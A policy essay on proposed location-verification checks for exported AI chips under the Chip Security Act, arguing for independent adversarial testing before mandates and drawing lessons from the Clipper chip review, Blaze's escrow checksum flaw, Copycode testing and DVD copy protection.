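If policymakers want location verification, CSET's study recommends that regulators first let each responsible company choose its method, so that industry can develop, test and evaluate solutions. After a testing period, the Bureau could require one or more approaches or leave the choice open. This would mean requiring a check now and deciding later which methods, if any, to mandate.

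A further recommendation is to make one body responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be and verifying that it is there, even after several resales. Another is to have a third party certified by the Bureau operate the servers, because a chipmaker that checked its own sales would have a conflict of interest. CNAS proposed a rule that could supply the necessary records by requiring companies to notify the Bureau whenever they export a controlled chip, move it on to another country or transfer its ownership.

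The Chip Security Act similarly accepts several kinds of mechanism. The version that the House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the law takes effect. Rehman points out that Commerce could act before the one-year deadline. But the Act is looser than CSET's advice in one respect, because it accepts a company's assurance, which is not one of the two methods that CSET thinks qualify.

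Supporters can reasonably expect some faults to become apparent in use. If honest customers' chips kept failing the checks because of slow connections, those customers would complain, and the operator could adjust the time limits or add servers.

Successful cheating is much harder to learn from. A smuggled chip that passes its check looks the same in the records as a chip that never moved, so a system could fail for years while its results seemed excellent. To detect this, inspectors would need to visit a random sample of chips that had passed, as well as those that pings had flagged, and compare what they found with the records. Seventy visits a month might reveal widespread cheating, but probably not a few well-hidden cases.

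### Whether a weak check would encourage riskier exports

The main objection to starting early is that officials may trust the check too much and approve exports that they would otherwise refuse. The sponsors themselves hope that better checks will open new markets. In simplified form,

chips lost = chips exported × share diverted × (1 − share of diversion that the check stops).

Suppose that, without a location check, exporters send 100,000 chips to risky destinations and smugglers divert 10 per cent, or 10,000. A check that stops half of the diversion reduces the loss to 5,000. But if officials believe that it stops 90 per cent, they might approve 400,000 chips and expect to lose only 4,000. They would actually lose 20,000, twice as many as with no check. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an imperfect check can make matters worse if officials overestimate it and relax the rules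 accordingly.

Supporters reply that officials should limit what they allow based on a check. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes wider market access for chips with certified security features, but would not extend it to China or Russia, because owners there might circumvent the checks. Avellar's layered approach would also reduce reliance on the check by treating a passed ping as only one piece of evidence, alongside inspections and research into the buyer's ownership and business.

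This is a good answer for direct sales to China, but it is less reassuring for countries such as Malaysia, where buyers might gain easier access to chips and trade data already suggest large-scale smuggling. To decide how many more chips to allow there, officials would need to know how often the check fails.

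## The case for adversarial testing before any requirement takes effect

One way to learn how often a location check fails is to have outsiders try to cheat it before exporters have to use it. Under the middle position on mandates, a government may be justified in requiring a security mechanism, but only after it has settled on a concrete design and people with no stake in that design have tried to break it.

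### What "Keys Under Doormats" asked for

The best-known statement of the position comes from a dispute over encryption. By 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were pressing for police access to encrypted messages and devices. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, many of whom had written the 1990s analysis of key recovery, examined the idea in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper recommended that anyone proposing regulations "should first present concrete technical requirements" for industry, academics and the public to analyse.

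"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on government access to encrypted data, complained that there was no specific proposal to examine. FBI director James Comey had said that he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and British prime minister David Cameron wanted no communication to be beyond the reach of a warrant, but neither described a system. The researchers had to make up their own examples, a messaging service and an encrypted phone, and guess what the police would need from each.

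They wanted details because security fails much more often in the engineering than in the mathematics. Heartbleed was an elementary programming error in OpenSSL, the software that about two-thirds of websites used for encrypted connections. It stayed in the code for two years and left 17 per cent of websites open to data theft. A reviewer who had seen only a description of the encryption method could not have found it.

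Flaws caused by government rules can also outlast the rules. In the 1990s, US export controls kept strong encryption out of many products. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, but Abelson and colleagues found that websites in 2015 still had weaknesses dating from the controls, partly because operators did not want to lose visitors who used old software.

The group listed questions that it wanted answered in detail before anyone drafted legislation. Several apply directly to chips:

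- How would engineers test prototypes, and how long would companies have to comply?
- Would the technical details be public and open to review?
- Who would test or certify that finished products worked as intended?
- Who would be liable if a faulty mechanism exposed people's data, and what would happen when its secret keys leaked?
- How would the government monitor effectiveness, cost and abuse, and when would it end the programme?

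The question about abuse matters because people can misuse a system that works as designed. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled wiretaps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, and testing the equipment beforehand would probably not have stopped them.

The group considered police access to encrypted data unworkable and said that legislators should "reject out of hand" any proposal without a concrete design and adequate answers. But some of its reasons do not apply to location checks. It argued that police access would end forward secrecy, the practice of deleting keys straight after use so that a later theft does not expose earlier messages. A location check does not touch the customer's messages. The group also argued that the police would use the access secretly, which makes testing harder, but nobody needs to hide a location check from the chip's owner. One can therefore consistently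 want the same procedure for chips and expect a better result.

No comparable joint appeal seems to exist for AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mechanisms "untested" to argue against the bill, not to propose a test. CSET comes closer by recommending a testing period before regulators require any particular method. But companies would already be using the checks by then, and industry would do much of the testing.

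### What the bill examines, and when

The Chip Security Act is more specific than Comey was, because it names ping-based checks and landmark servers. It still does not contain a design that anyone could attack. The June 2026 text from Huizenga accepts pings that use "secure" software or firmware, but does not explain how anyone would establish that the software is secure. It leaves such matters to the Commerce Secretary, on this timetable:

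| Latest date | What the Secretary must or may do |
|---|---|
| On enactment | Begin a first assessment of possible mechanisms |
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the mechanisms to be proposed |
| 270 days after enactment | Publish a proposed rule |
| 1 year after enactment | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism |
| 2 years after enactment | Report on a second assessment, covering possible improvements, then repeat it annually for three years |
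| 2 years after completing that assessment | May require improved mechanisms |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first report would be due in late July 2027 and the second assessment at the end of 2028.

In the first assessment, the Secretary must identify possible mechanisms, develop incentives for companies to adopt them and analyse their costs. The Secretary must also recommend a set that is technically feasible, cost-effective and able to "effectively detect diversion and smuggling". The text does not require anyone to try to cheat the mechanisms, though a diligent official might well decide that nobody can judge their effectiveness without trying.

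The bill requires an explicit analysis of attacks only in the second assessment, which must cover the potential for new vulnerabilities, how susceptible the methods are to tampering or disabling, and the expected cost of tampering "at-scale". The cost at scale is especially useful for judging an attack that can be repeated on many chips. Suppose a group spends $1 million finding a way to defeat the check and $50 applying it to each chip. Over 100,000 chips, that comes to $60 a chip, which would hardly deter anyone smuggling processors worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

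Even the second assessment might not examine the mechanisms already in force. The Secretary has to examine "methods and strategies that prevent" tampering with chips, and then analyse how susceptible those methods are. Read literally, this wording covers proposed defences but not the location check that Commerce required a year earlier. The assessment is meant to improve the existing mechanisms, so a sensible official would look for their weaknesses too, but the text does not clearly require it.

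The order of the two assessments also raises the risk that officials will relax export rules because they overestimate a security mechanism. The first report must include any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips that have such a mechanism, so Congress could receive that advice about 17 months before any analysis of tampering.

The Secretary conducts both assessments, and no provision calls for independent testing at either stage. The bill does not stop the Secretary from commissioning outsiders to attack a mechanism, but they would have little time if they first saw the design in the proposed rule. The final rule is due 95 days later. Before then, the outsiders would have to obtain chips, attack them and report their findings, and officials would have to make any changes. The outsiders would have 155 days if they started from the first report. That report must be unclassified,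 but it may have a classified annex, and most outsiders could not review a design that officials put in the annex.

### Consultation and safeguards

The bill's consultation duties vary in strength. During the first assessment, the Secretary "shall" consult companies, specialists and researchers, and must use their feedback to ensure that the mechanisms work in practice, can operate at scale and follow good security practice. For the rule itself, the Secretary must consult the public but only "should" repeat this process with specialists.

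When publishing the proposed rule, the Secretary must also ask for public feedback on who has to comply, how organisations should share information securely and how they should submit notifications. These topics are useful, but they don't include whether the mechanism can be defeated.

The main protection for chip users is the clause on kill switches, geofencing, hardware changes and cybersecurity. It limits what the bill directs the Secretary to require, but preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. The bill sets out no procedure for deciding whether a mechanism would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. An independent test would supply evidence for that decision.

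A stronger duty later in the bill requires the Secretary to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but it applies only to the improved mechanisms that may follow the second assessment, not to the first mechanisms.

The bill's waiver would not help much if researchers broke a mechanism after it became compulsory. The Secretary may waive requirements only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips not covered by the rules. A serious security flaw alone would not meet all three conditions. The Secretary might instead switch to another accepted mechanism, but customers could remain exposed during the change.

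Officials may also learn less from experience than they would have under an earlier draft. The March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering, but under the June text the rule "may" include one.

### How much smuggling a delay would allow

The most serious objection to testing first is that smuggling continues in the meantime. A rough formula gives the cost:

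extra chips lost = chips smuggled per month × months of delay × share that the check would have stopped.

The estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is nearly 19,000 a month. If a review delayed the check by six months, and the check would have stopped half the smuggling, the delay would let about 56,000 more chips be smuggled. At the lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips in the year, it would be about 2,500. If smugglers already had a cheap way to fool the check, so that it stopped only a tenth, the delay would let through about 11,000 more even at the higher rate. The harm from waiting thus depends heavily on how well the check works against cheats, which the review would measure.

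A review need not cause a six-month delay, or any delay. The bill already allows a year, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is already in use, so testers could start on it before Commerce proposes a rule. Reviewing a different product later would take more work, but the testers could build on their earlier work.

Still, some supporters think a year is already too long. Rehman fears that December 2027 could be too late for even basic mechanisms, given how soon she expects dangerous AI, and wants Commerce to act well ahead of its deadlines. Doing so would leave less time for testing. Anyone who shares her forecast has good reason to accept a less thorough review, but not necessarily to skip it.

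### Starting with inspections

Another objection is that the first requirement may involve no new technology. The Secretary could satisfy it with audits at buyers' sites or with company assurances, and delaying an audit until hardware researchers had finished attacking a chip would make little sense.

This is right, and it narrows the case for testing first. An inspector who counts servers adds no code to them and gives intruders no new way in. Commerce could require inspections immediately while outsiders tested the electronic check. The bill lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies, which would make a gradual start easier. Requiring testing first is most defensible for mechanisms that add software or circuits to the chip, but it is too strict if it covers every requirement.

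Inspections need their own testing, because people can cheat them too. Rehman points to nuclear inspections, which include random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. A short trial in which a cooperative company tried to conceal missing chips would show whether the proposed visits were good enough.

Electronic checks may come into use before any mandate, even though inspections are also an option. Nvidia is already requiring cloud firms abroad to use its software. A rule requiring adversarial testing before a mandate would not cover software that a supplier imposes by contract, even if Commerce later relied on it.

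### Review as a way to stall

Chipmakers that dislike a mandate could also support a review to postpone the mandate. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to oppose his chip bill. The industry's public doubts about feasibility also look less sincere if Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances is right.

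But opponents can gain time without a review. In the May 2025 version of the Act, as Rehman notes, the first requirement was due after 180 days and the second assessment after one year. Both periods have since doubled, and the duty to require improved mechanisms has become optional. Rehman assumes that industry pressure was responsible, which is plausible but unproven. Congress has added six months to the first deadline but has not required any testing during that time.

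The greater risk is a review with no agreed end. An opponent could demand proof that no flaw remains, which no test can provide. Abelson and colleagues mention the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity. Its designers published it in 1978, and a researcher found a security flaw in it 17 years later, in 1995. If a government waited for every such flaw to emerge, it would never require a security mechanism.

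A review therefore needs a deadline and a standard for failure, both set before it begins. The standard could combine the bill's own measure, the cost of tampering at scale, with a separate limit on harm to users. The rules would also have to cover a maker that withheld chips or documents. If the requirement took effect on schedule unless reviewers reported a failure, the maker would gain nothing by obstructing them. But the government might then be requiring a mechanism that nobody had properly tested, so inspections would be a safer fallback.

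Congressional leaders have already agreed to include the Act in the defence bill, so the Commerce Department is now more likely than Congress to add a review. The June text would allow this. The Secretary could bring the analysis of tampering forward into the first assessment, and the later requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" that assessment's recommendations. The Secretary could therefore recommend starting with inspections and adding pings after a successful test. But the Act would not require the Secretary to commission a test.

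## The Clipper chip and its closed expert review

In 1993 the US government asked outsiders to examine the Clipper chip before adopting it as a standard. The chip encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen. Five experts with access to its secret cipher judged it strong and left the rest of the system for a later report. Within a year, a researcher at AT&T found that users could evade the part meant to guarantee the government's access.

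No law mandated the use of Clipper. The government relied instead on its buying power and on export controls, which covered encryption under the same rules as weapons. A company that built in key escrow could export strong encryption freely. Some executives feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a compulsory one, according to a New York Times story by John Markoff, transcribed in Palmer (1994), *NYT article*.

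In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) traces the Clipper plan to a telephone device that AT&T announced in 1992, which would encrypt calls using DES, the standard cipher of the time. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, hurriedly drew up an escrow system, and AT&T agreed to switch to it. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip.

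Escrow appealed to politicians because it seemed to let them avoid choosing between privacy and policing. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy, reports that Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, remembered Vice President Al Gore saying that escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

### How escrow was meant to work

Two Clipper phones agreed on a fresh key for each call, the session key, and used it with a cipher named Skipjack to scramble the conversation. Each phone also sent a block of 128 bits, the law enforcement access field. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe its contents:

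- the session key, encrypted with a "unit key" that was different in every chip (80 bits);
- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key, which the receiving chip used to detect a false or damaged field (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared. A secure facility programmed the keys into each chip and split a copy of the unit key into two parts. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency for computer standards, and the other to the Treasury. Each part was as long as the key and revealed nothing about it without the other.

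To listen to a call, investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would:

1. intercept the call and use the family key to read the chip's serial number;
2. send the serial number to both agencies, certifying that they had legal authority;
3. combine the two parts that the agencies supplied, which gave them the unit key;
4. use the unit key to recover the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

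Both phones used the same session key, so one phone's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation.

In mid-1994, it took two people to open a safe holding parts of the escrowed keys, and officers carried the parts on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages. The government planned to automate this process and cut the wait for keys to two hours.

Those precautions addressed the risk that someone would misuse the keys. A different safeguard had to ensure that users sent a genuine access field. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a field with a valid 16-bit checksum. It could not check anything else, because it did not have the other chip's serial number or unit key. Investigators were not party to the call and could not reject a useless field themselves, so their access depended on the checksum.

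The government also classified both Skipjack and the method of making the access field, to stop anyone from building a compatible product without escrow. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the secret keys protected the users, and the secrecy of the design was supposed to protect the enforcement of escrow.

### What the five experts examined

Businesses had little reason to trust a secret cipher from a spying agency, and some critics suspected a hidden "trap door". President Clinton therefore directed officials to offer "respected experts from outside the government" access to the cipher's confidential details. The experts could then report their findings publicly.

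NIST invited 11 experts to review the cipher, on condition that they obtain security clearances and keep its workings secret. Six declined, according to a San Jose Mercury News report that Farber (1993) reposted as *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

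The review was closed and not fully independent. The reviewers disclosed in their report that Maher was working on the AT&T telephone that would contain the chip. Denning became one of Clipper's best-known defenders, though the evidence may simply have convinced her.

The group met on 21–23 June 1993 at a research centre that did classified work, and again on 19–21 July. At the first meeting, Skipjack's designer explained the cipher in full, and NSA staff described how they had tested it. The members then worked separately on tasks that suited their interests and availability. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) published the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on 28 July, five weeks after the first meeting.

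They first considered an attacker who tries every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, and Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES. Assuming that the cost of computing power halved every 18 months, they calculated:

24 doublings × 1.5 years = 36 years

before breaking Skipjack this way would cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

It was harder to rule out a weakness in the cipher that would allow a much faster attack. The reviewers acknowledged that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's, or of the one DES had received, would have taken "many man-years of effort", and that they lacked the time. They concentrated instead on how the NSA had designed and evaluated the cipher. The agency told them that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year.

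The reviewers also ran tests of their own. They checked whether the cipher's output looked random, searched for patterns that would make some keys weak, and examined whether the cipher was open to differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. Denning carried out many of the tests at the NSA, whose staff helped program and run them. The group found no shortcut for breaking the cipher and concluded that there was "no significant risk" of one.

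The sponsor had therefore done most of the adversarial work behind that conclusion. The five reviewers could judge whether the NSA's account was coherent and could repeat a few tests, but six days of meetings and some work in between could not replace years of attempts by people outside the agency. Other outsiders could not easily repeat the review either. Sobel (1993) reported that NIST produced only a copy of the invitation letter when the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility requested the records, and that any others would be at the NSA.

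### The report that never came

Brickell and colleagues knew that a strong cipher alone did not make a system secure. They had looked at more than the cipher, Skipjack, and NSA staff had briefed them on the law enforcement access field. But parts of the system, particularly key escrow, were still being designed, so the group published its verdict on Skipjack and left everything else for a final report.

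Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold competing encryption, had already complained that the experts would see only part of Clipper. He told the Mercury News that there were "a million other places" to interfere with it. He was right about the review's scope, but he was thinking of ways to steal users' messages rather than ways for users to escape the wiretap.

The government adopted Clipper's technology as the Escrowed Encryption Standard on 4 February 1994 without the review group's final report. On 3 May, Denning told Congress in her *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (1994) that the chip and its escrow system were "a technically sound approach", although the group's published findings covered only the cipher.

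The final report appears never to have come out. Stewart contributed to the Cypherpunks mailing list, where many of Clipper's critics exchanged news. In June 1994 he wrote that Denning had told him in March to expect the report soon (Stewart 1994). That September, Denning and Smid cited only the interim report, although Denning was a reviewer and Smid managed the escrow programme. Stewart was still asking for the final report in 1996, in a message copied to Denning (Stewart 1996). He acknowledged that the group might have issued one without advertising it widely, but none has come to light.

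### How Blaze obtained the hardware

Early in 1994, a group from the NSA and the FBI came to Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, to explain key escrow to the staff. Matt Blaze, a young security researcher there, called them "surprisingly forthcoming" in *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Blaze, 1994). He and his colleague Steven Bellovin asked half-jokingly whether they could publish a summary, and the visitors agreed.

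The summary kept to the facts at a time when most online discussion of Clipper was hostile. A week after it appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters. He left with prototypes of the Tessera card, a plug-in device for encrypting e-mail and files on personal computers. The card contained a more advanced chip than Clipper, with the same escrow system. The agency asked only that he try the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it. When he asked to publish his results, the agency again agreed.

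The card made the research much easier because it already had a documented software interface. To experiment with a Clipper phone, Blaze would have had to remove the chip, work out its connections and build equipment to communicate with it. His access therefore depended on the sponsor's goodwill, but the NSA did not control what he investigated or said about it.

He also worked for AT&T, which sold the Clipper phone, and some of its executives could not understand why he would publish flaws in it. Bell Labs managers defended him regardless of the effect on sales or on relations with the government. With less supportive managers, he might have been unable to publish even though he had the hardware and the NSA's permission.

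### A checksum that was too short

Most public criticism of Clipper concerned either politics or the secret cipher. Blaze instead studied how the devices stopped people from using the cipher without giving the government access, which he could investigate without classified information.

He found that several safeguards worked. The card rejected an access field left over from an earlier session, for instance, and a field with even one altered bit. But the checksum had only 16 bits, and so only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. A user could obtain a field with a valid checksum and useless contents by trial and error. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds for each attempt, which gives an average time of

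65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The recipient's unmodified device would then accept the message, but investigators who intercepted it would find only random numbers where the serial number and session key should have been. Blaze also found that two users who modified their software could avoid government access more simply, although such software might not work with ordinary devices.

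The flaw undermined the enforcement of escrow, but it did not help anyone read another person's messages or forge a signature. Blaze noted that users who evaded escrow were in one sense safer, since nobody could use the access field against them. The flaw did not affect the reviewers' confidence in the cipher, and a criminal could now use that strong cipher without being exposed to the wiretap.

Others could also copy the break. Writing the software would take some expertise, but installing it probably would not, and Blaze expected such programs to spread over the internet as other software did. He compared this with pirate cable TV decoders and copied software, where people had tended to find ways around moderate safeguards quickly.

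The checksum's length was public before Blaze published. He credited Ken Shirriff with pointing out its possible weakness in an online discussion in January 1994, a few days before the government adopted the standard. Blaze's experiments showed that the weakness was real and measured how much effort a user would need to exploit it.

### The government's reply

Markoff's story appeared on the front page of the New York Times on 2 June 1994. NSA officials did not dispute the flaw. The same day, NIST asserted in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could nullify the access feature with enough time and trouble. NIST stressed that users' privacy was intact and that the delay ruled out the method for telephone calls. It gave the delay as 28 minutes, the figure in Blaze's May draft.

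A longer fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, explained why the checksum was so short. Communications engineers worried that a single transmission error in the access field could prevent a call from connecting, and industry at first opposed any checksum. It eventually accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of these. The designers had originally allowed 25 bits for the serial number but raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could make chips. That left

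128 − 80 − 32 = 16 bits.

A 25-bit serial number would have left room for a 23-bit checksum. An average search on Blaze's equipment would then have taken 128 times as long, or more than three and a half days. The designers had made enforcement much weaker to keep manufacturing flexible, which may have been reasonable for a telephone. The detail in this account makes it plausible that they understood the weakness from the start, as NIST maintained, although the agency said so only after the story broke.

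The reply was largely right about phone calls. Blaze himself wrote that 42 minutes was too long to wait for a phone conversation. Denning and Smid added that the AT&T phone had no external connection for testing access fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

The designers had judged a 16-bit checksum adequate for the "first intended application", the telephone. Their reasoning was much less convincing for the Tessera card, which used the same checksum, because e-mail and stored files can tolerate a delay. Blaze built a small file-encryption program to test this and found that the user would hardly notice the delay. He also calculated that 60 cards working together would reduce the search to under 45 seconds.

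NIST promised extra safeguards in the production cards. Denning and Smid expected a counter that could pause or lock a card after too many false fields. Bruce Schneier, who was not impressed, reports in his textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that the NSA instead made the card reset after ten false fields, which lengthened the average search by only about 10 per cent, to 46 minutes.

Better repairs were possible but awkward. Blaze suggested storing less of the session key in the access field and using the freed space for a 32-bit checksum. At the speed he measured, an average search would then take one card about five years, and investigators would need only a few extra seconds to recover the missing part of the key. A larger field would have allowed an even longer checksum but would have required re-engineering many of the chips, protocols and applications, and the government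 had already begun ordering Clipper phones.

A longer checksum would not have fixed every flaw. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995), Frankel and Yung reported that two cooperating users could defeat enforcement regardless of the field's size, and that criminals could cause the escrow agencies to release an innocent person's key. The second flaw compromised users' security, so NIST's assurance about privacy was true of Blaze's findings but not of the whole system.

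NIST also argued that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as encryption without escrow. This made Blaze's method less important, but NIST was also conceding that Clipper could not stop a determined criminal. Its value depended on criminals who were careless or did not know better. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer and critic of the plan, thought the government was counting on this. He cited Oliver North, the security-conscious White House aide whose e-mails investigators recovered from backup tapes he had ignored. Supporters of imperfect location checks for AI chips similarly rely on smugglers being careless or uninformed.

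### What happened when the cipher became public

The government published Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after it had abandoned Clipper. Academic cryptographers could then try to break the cipher that the five reviewers had examined in secret.

Within days, by 2 July, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a slightly weakened version of Skipjack, as they reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). They removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine two pieces of data. They could then find the key in seconds on a personal computer, given the encrypted forms of about 500 messages of their choosing. They concluded that Skipjack did not have "a large margin of safety".

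In 1999 Biham, Biryukov and Adi Shamir published an attack on a version of Skipjack with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated stages of scrambling. The attack was a warning about the design, but it took only slightly less work than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

Skipjack's record therefore supports the reviewers' main conclusion and their judgement that its strength did not depend on secrecy. But the reviewers had not told the public how thin its security margin was, which outsiders learned in about a week once they had the full design.

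### The limits of a review of one part

A critic wrote in June 1994 that the reviewers should have found Blaze's flaw themselves. Stewart joked in reply that they had shown "how strong the strong part of the Clipper system was". The joke was fair, because the Skipjack cipher drew on decades of NSA work and teams had been attacking it since 1987. The escrow system was newer, rushed and unfinished, so it needed outside testing more.

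The government had asked the experts to assess the cipher because doubts about it threatened sales. But its case for Clipper was that the police would keep their access, and nobody outside the government had tested whether they would before it adopted the standard. A review of a location check for AI chips would have the same gap if it examined only the digital signatures and the timing formula. Reviewers would also have to try to make a chip in the wrong place pass the check, on each product that would run the check.

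The five reviewers might not have found the flaw even with more time, or they may have known about it. If NIST's account is accurate, the NSA already understood the weakness, and the public lacked only a plain statement that users could defeat escrow in under an hour. A final report before February 1994 could have included that statement while the access field was still easier to change. Instead, officials adopted the standard based on a review that the five had called incomplete.

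Blaze wrote in 2011 that his discovery may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger mechanism. The growing store of users' keys would have been a tempting target, a danger the 1998 report on key recovery also stressed. Clipper also needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

He also doubted that the police had lost much. In 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. Those figures omit any wiretaps that investigators did not attempt because they expected encryption, but they are far from what supporters of escrow had feared. A thorough test of the access field could have led to a better checksum, but it could not have made an expensive chip competitive with free software or persuaded people to buy a phone that the government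 could tap.

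## How copy-protection schemes were broken

US law mandated very little copy protection, although people sometimes cite broken schemes as proof that hackers will break whatever technology a government mandates. Film studios, record companies and electronics firms designed the best-known schemes privately. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 then made it illegal to break such schemes or to sell tools for breaking them. Under the same Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, makers of electronics have no general duty to build products that respond to anyone's protection measures.

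Private copy-protection schemes are good evidence of how a control fails when the person trying to defeat it owns the device. The few government mandates are better evidence of how a government chooses a control. Before one of those mandates, Congress had a proposed mechanism tested.

### The test that stopped Copycode

In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed that every digital audio tape recorder sold in the United States contain a circuit to prevent copying. These recorders could make copies of copies with almost no loss of quality, which alarmed record companies. The bills in Congress relied on Copycode, a system from CBS Records. A record company would remove a narrow band of frequencies from the music, and a circuit in the recorder would detect the gap and stop the tape. Opponents told Congress that Copycode would spoil the sound, block legitimate recordings and be easy to defeat.

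Two congressional subcommittees asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that later became NIST, to find out. The recording industry and its opponents, the Home Recording Rights Coalition, agreed to share the cost. CBS supplied working equipment and circuit diagrams. The Bureau kept the diagrams confidential but told both sides that it would publish everything its own staff discovered.

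Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems*, answered three questions from Congress:

- **Did Copycode prevent recording?** Not reliably. On about half the tracks studied, the recorder copied protected music anyway. It also refused to record 16 of 502 unprotected tracks, which came from 10 of the 54 discs tested.
- **Did it harm the sound?** Sometimes. In one test, 15 experienced listeners compared protected and unprotected versions of ten pieces. For two of the pieces, 12 of the 15 identified the protected version, a score that guessing would produce less than 2 per cent of the time.
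- **Could people bypass it?** Easily. The engineers built circuits for five different methods, all of which worked, at a cost of around $100.

The Bureau was not fully independent, because it belonged to the executive branch, which had proposed the mandate. But it had not designed Copycode, and it published unwelcome results. The recording industry quickly dropped the system, as Stereophile's *DAT* recounts. Representative Robert Kastenmeier had helped request the test and opposed the bill, which died when that Congress ended (Kastenmeier 1990, *The Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990*).

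The report came out ten months after the hearing where the two sides clashed over Copycode. Unlike the Clipper reviewers, the Bureau's engineers tried to defeat the enforcement mechanism itself, on working equipment, while legislators could still reject it.

### What US law did require

Record companies and electronics makers then negotiated a replacement, the Serial Copy Management System, in Athens in 1989. It lets people make any number of copies from an original recording but stops them from copying the copies. The recorder reads codes sent with the digital signal to determine whether the music is copyrighted and whether it comes from an original. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992) noted that, unlike Copycode, the new system did not affect the sound.

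The Audio Home Recording Act became law in October 1992. It bars anyone from importing, making or distributing a digital audio recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System, an equivalent, or another system that the Secretary of Commerce has certified as preventing serial copying.

The mandate was narrow. The system allowed first copies, and songwriters and music publishers complained that they lost money from them. The system also depended on recorders acting on a label attached to the music, and the law exempted professional machines. The law's definition of a recorder covered only products designed or marketed mainly for making private copies of music, which excluded ordinary computers. People later did much of their copying on computers, so even a perfect mechanism in tape recorders would not have stopped it.

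The DMCA contained a second mandate, for analogue video recorders. From April 2000, most new home recorders had to respond to a copy-control signal by either refusing to record or producing a badly distorted picture. *Internet Law 2006* (2006), a set of teaching notes, identifies the technology as Macrovision's. Congress allowed film companies to put the signal on video cassettes and pay-per-view programmes, for example, but did not allow broadcasters to use it to stop viewers from taping ordinary free television.

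The third mandate never took effect. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered makers of digital television receivers to recognise a "broadcast flag" from July 2005. The flag was a code in the broadcast that would stop a receiver from redistributing a programme, for instance over the internet. The FCC conceded that mass redistribution was not imminent but wanted to act before it began. One criticism was that the flag would not protect programmes adequately.

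A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's broadcast flag rule in 2005, before the deadline. The ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that Congress had given the FCC no authority over what a receiver does after a broadcast ends. The judges did not decide whether the flag would have worked, and pirates never had a chance to test it.

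### The DVD scrambling system

Film studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because buyers could make near-perfect copies. In mid-1996, electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for the studios. CSS encrypted the film on a DVD, and licensed players contained the secret keys and method needed to decrypt it. Manufacturers paid an administrative fee for these secrets and promised to keep them confidential. Because the design was secret, independent cryptographers could not openly examine it before the studios began selling DVDs in 1997.

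CSS had been on the market for less than three years when it was broken. According to the appeals court's decision in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001), Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player for Windows in September 1999 and extracted its secrets. He seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player.

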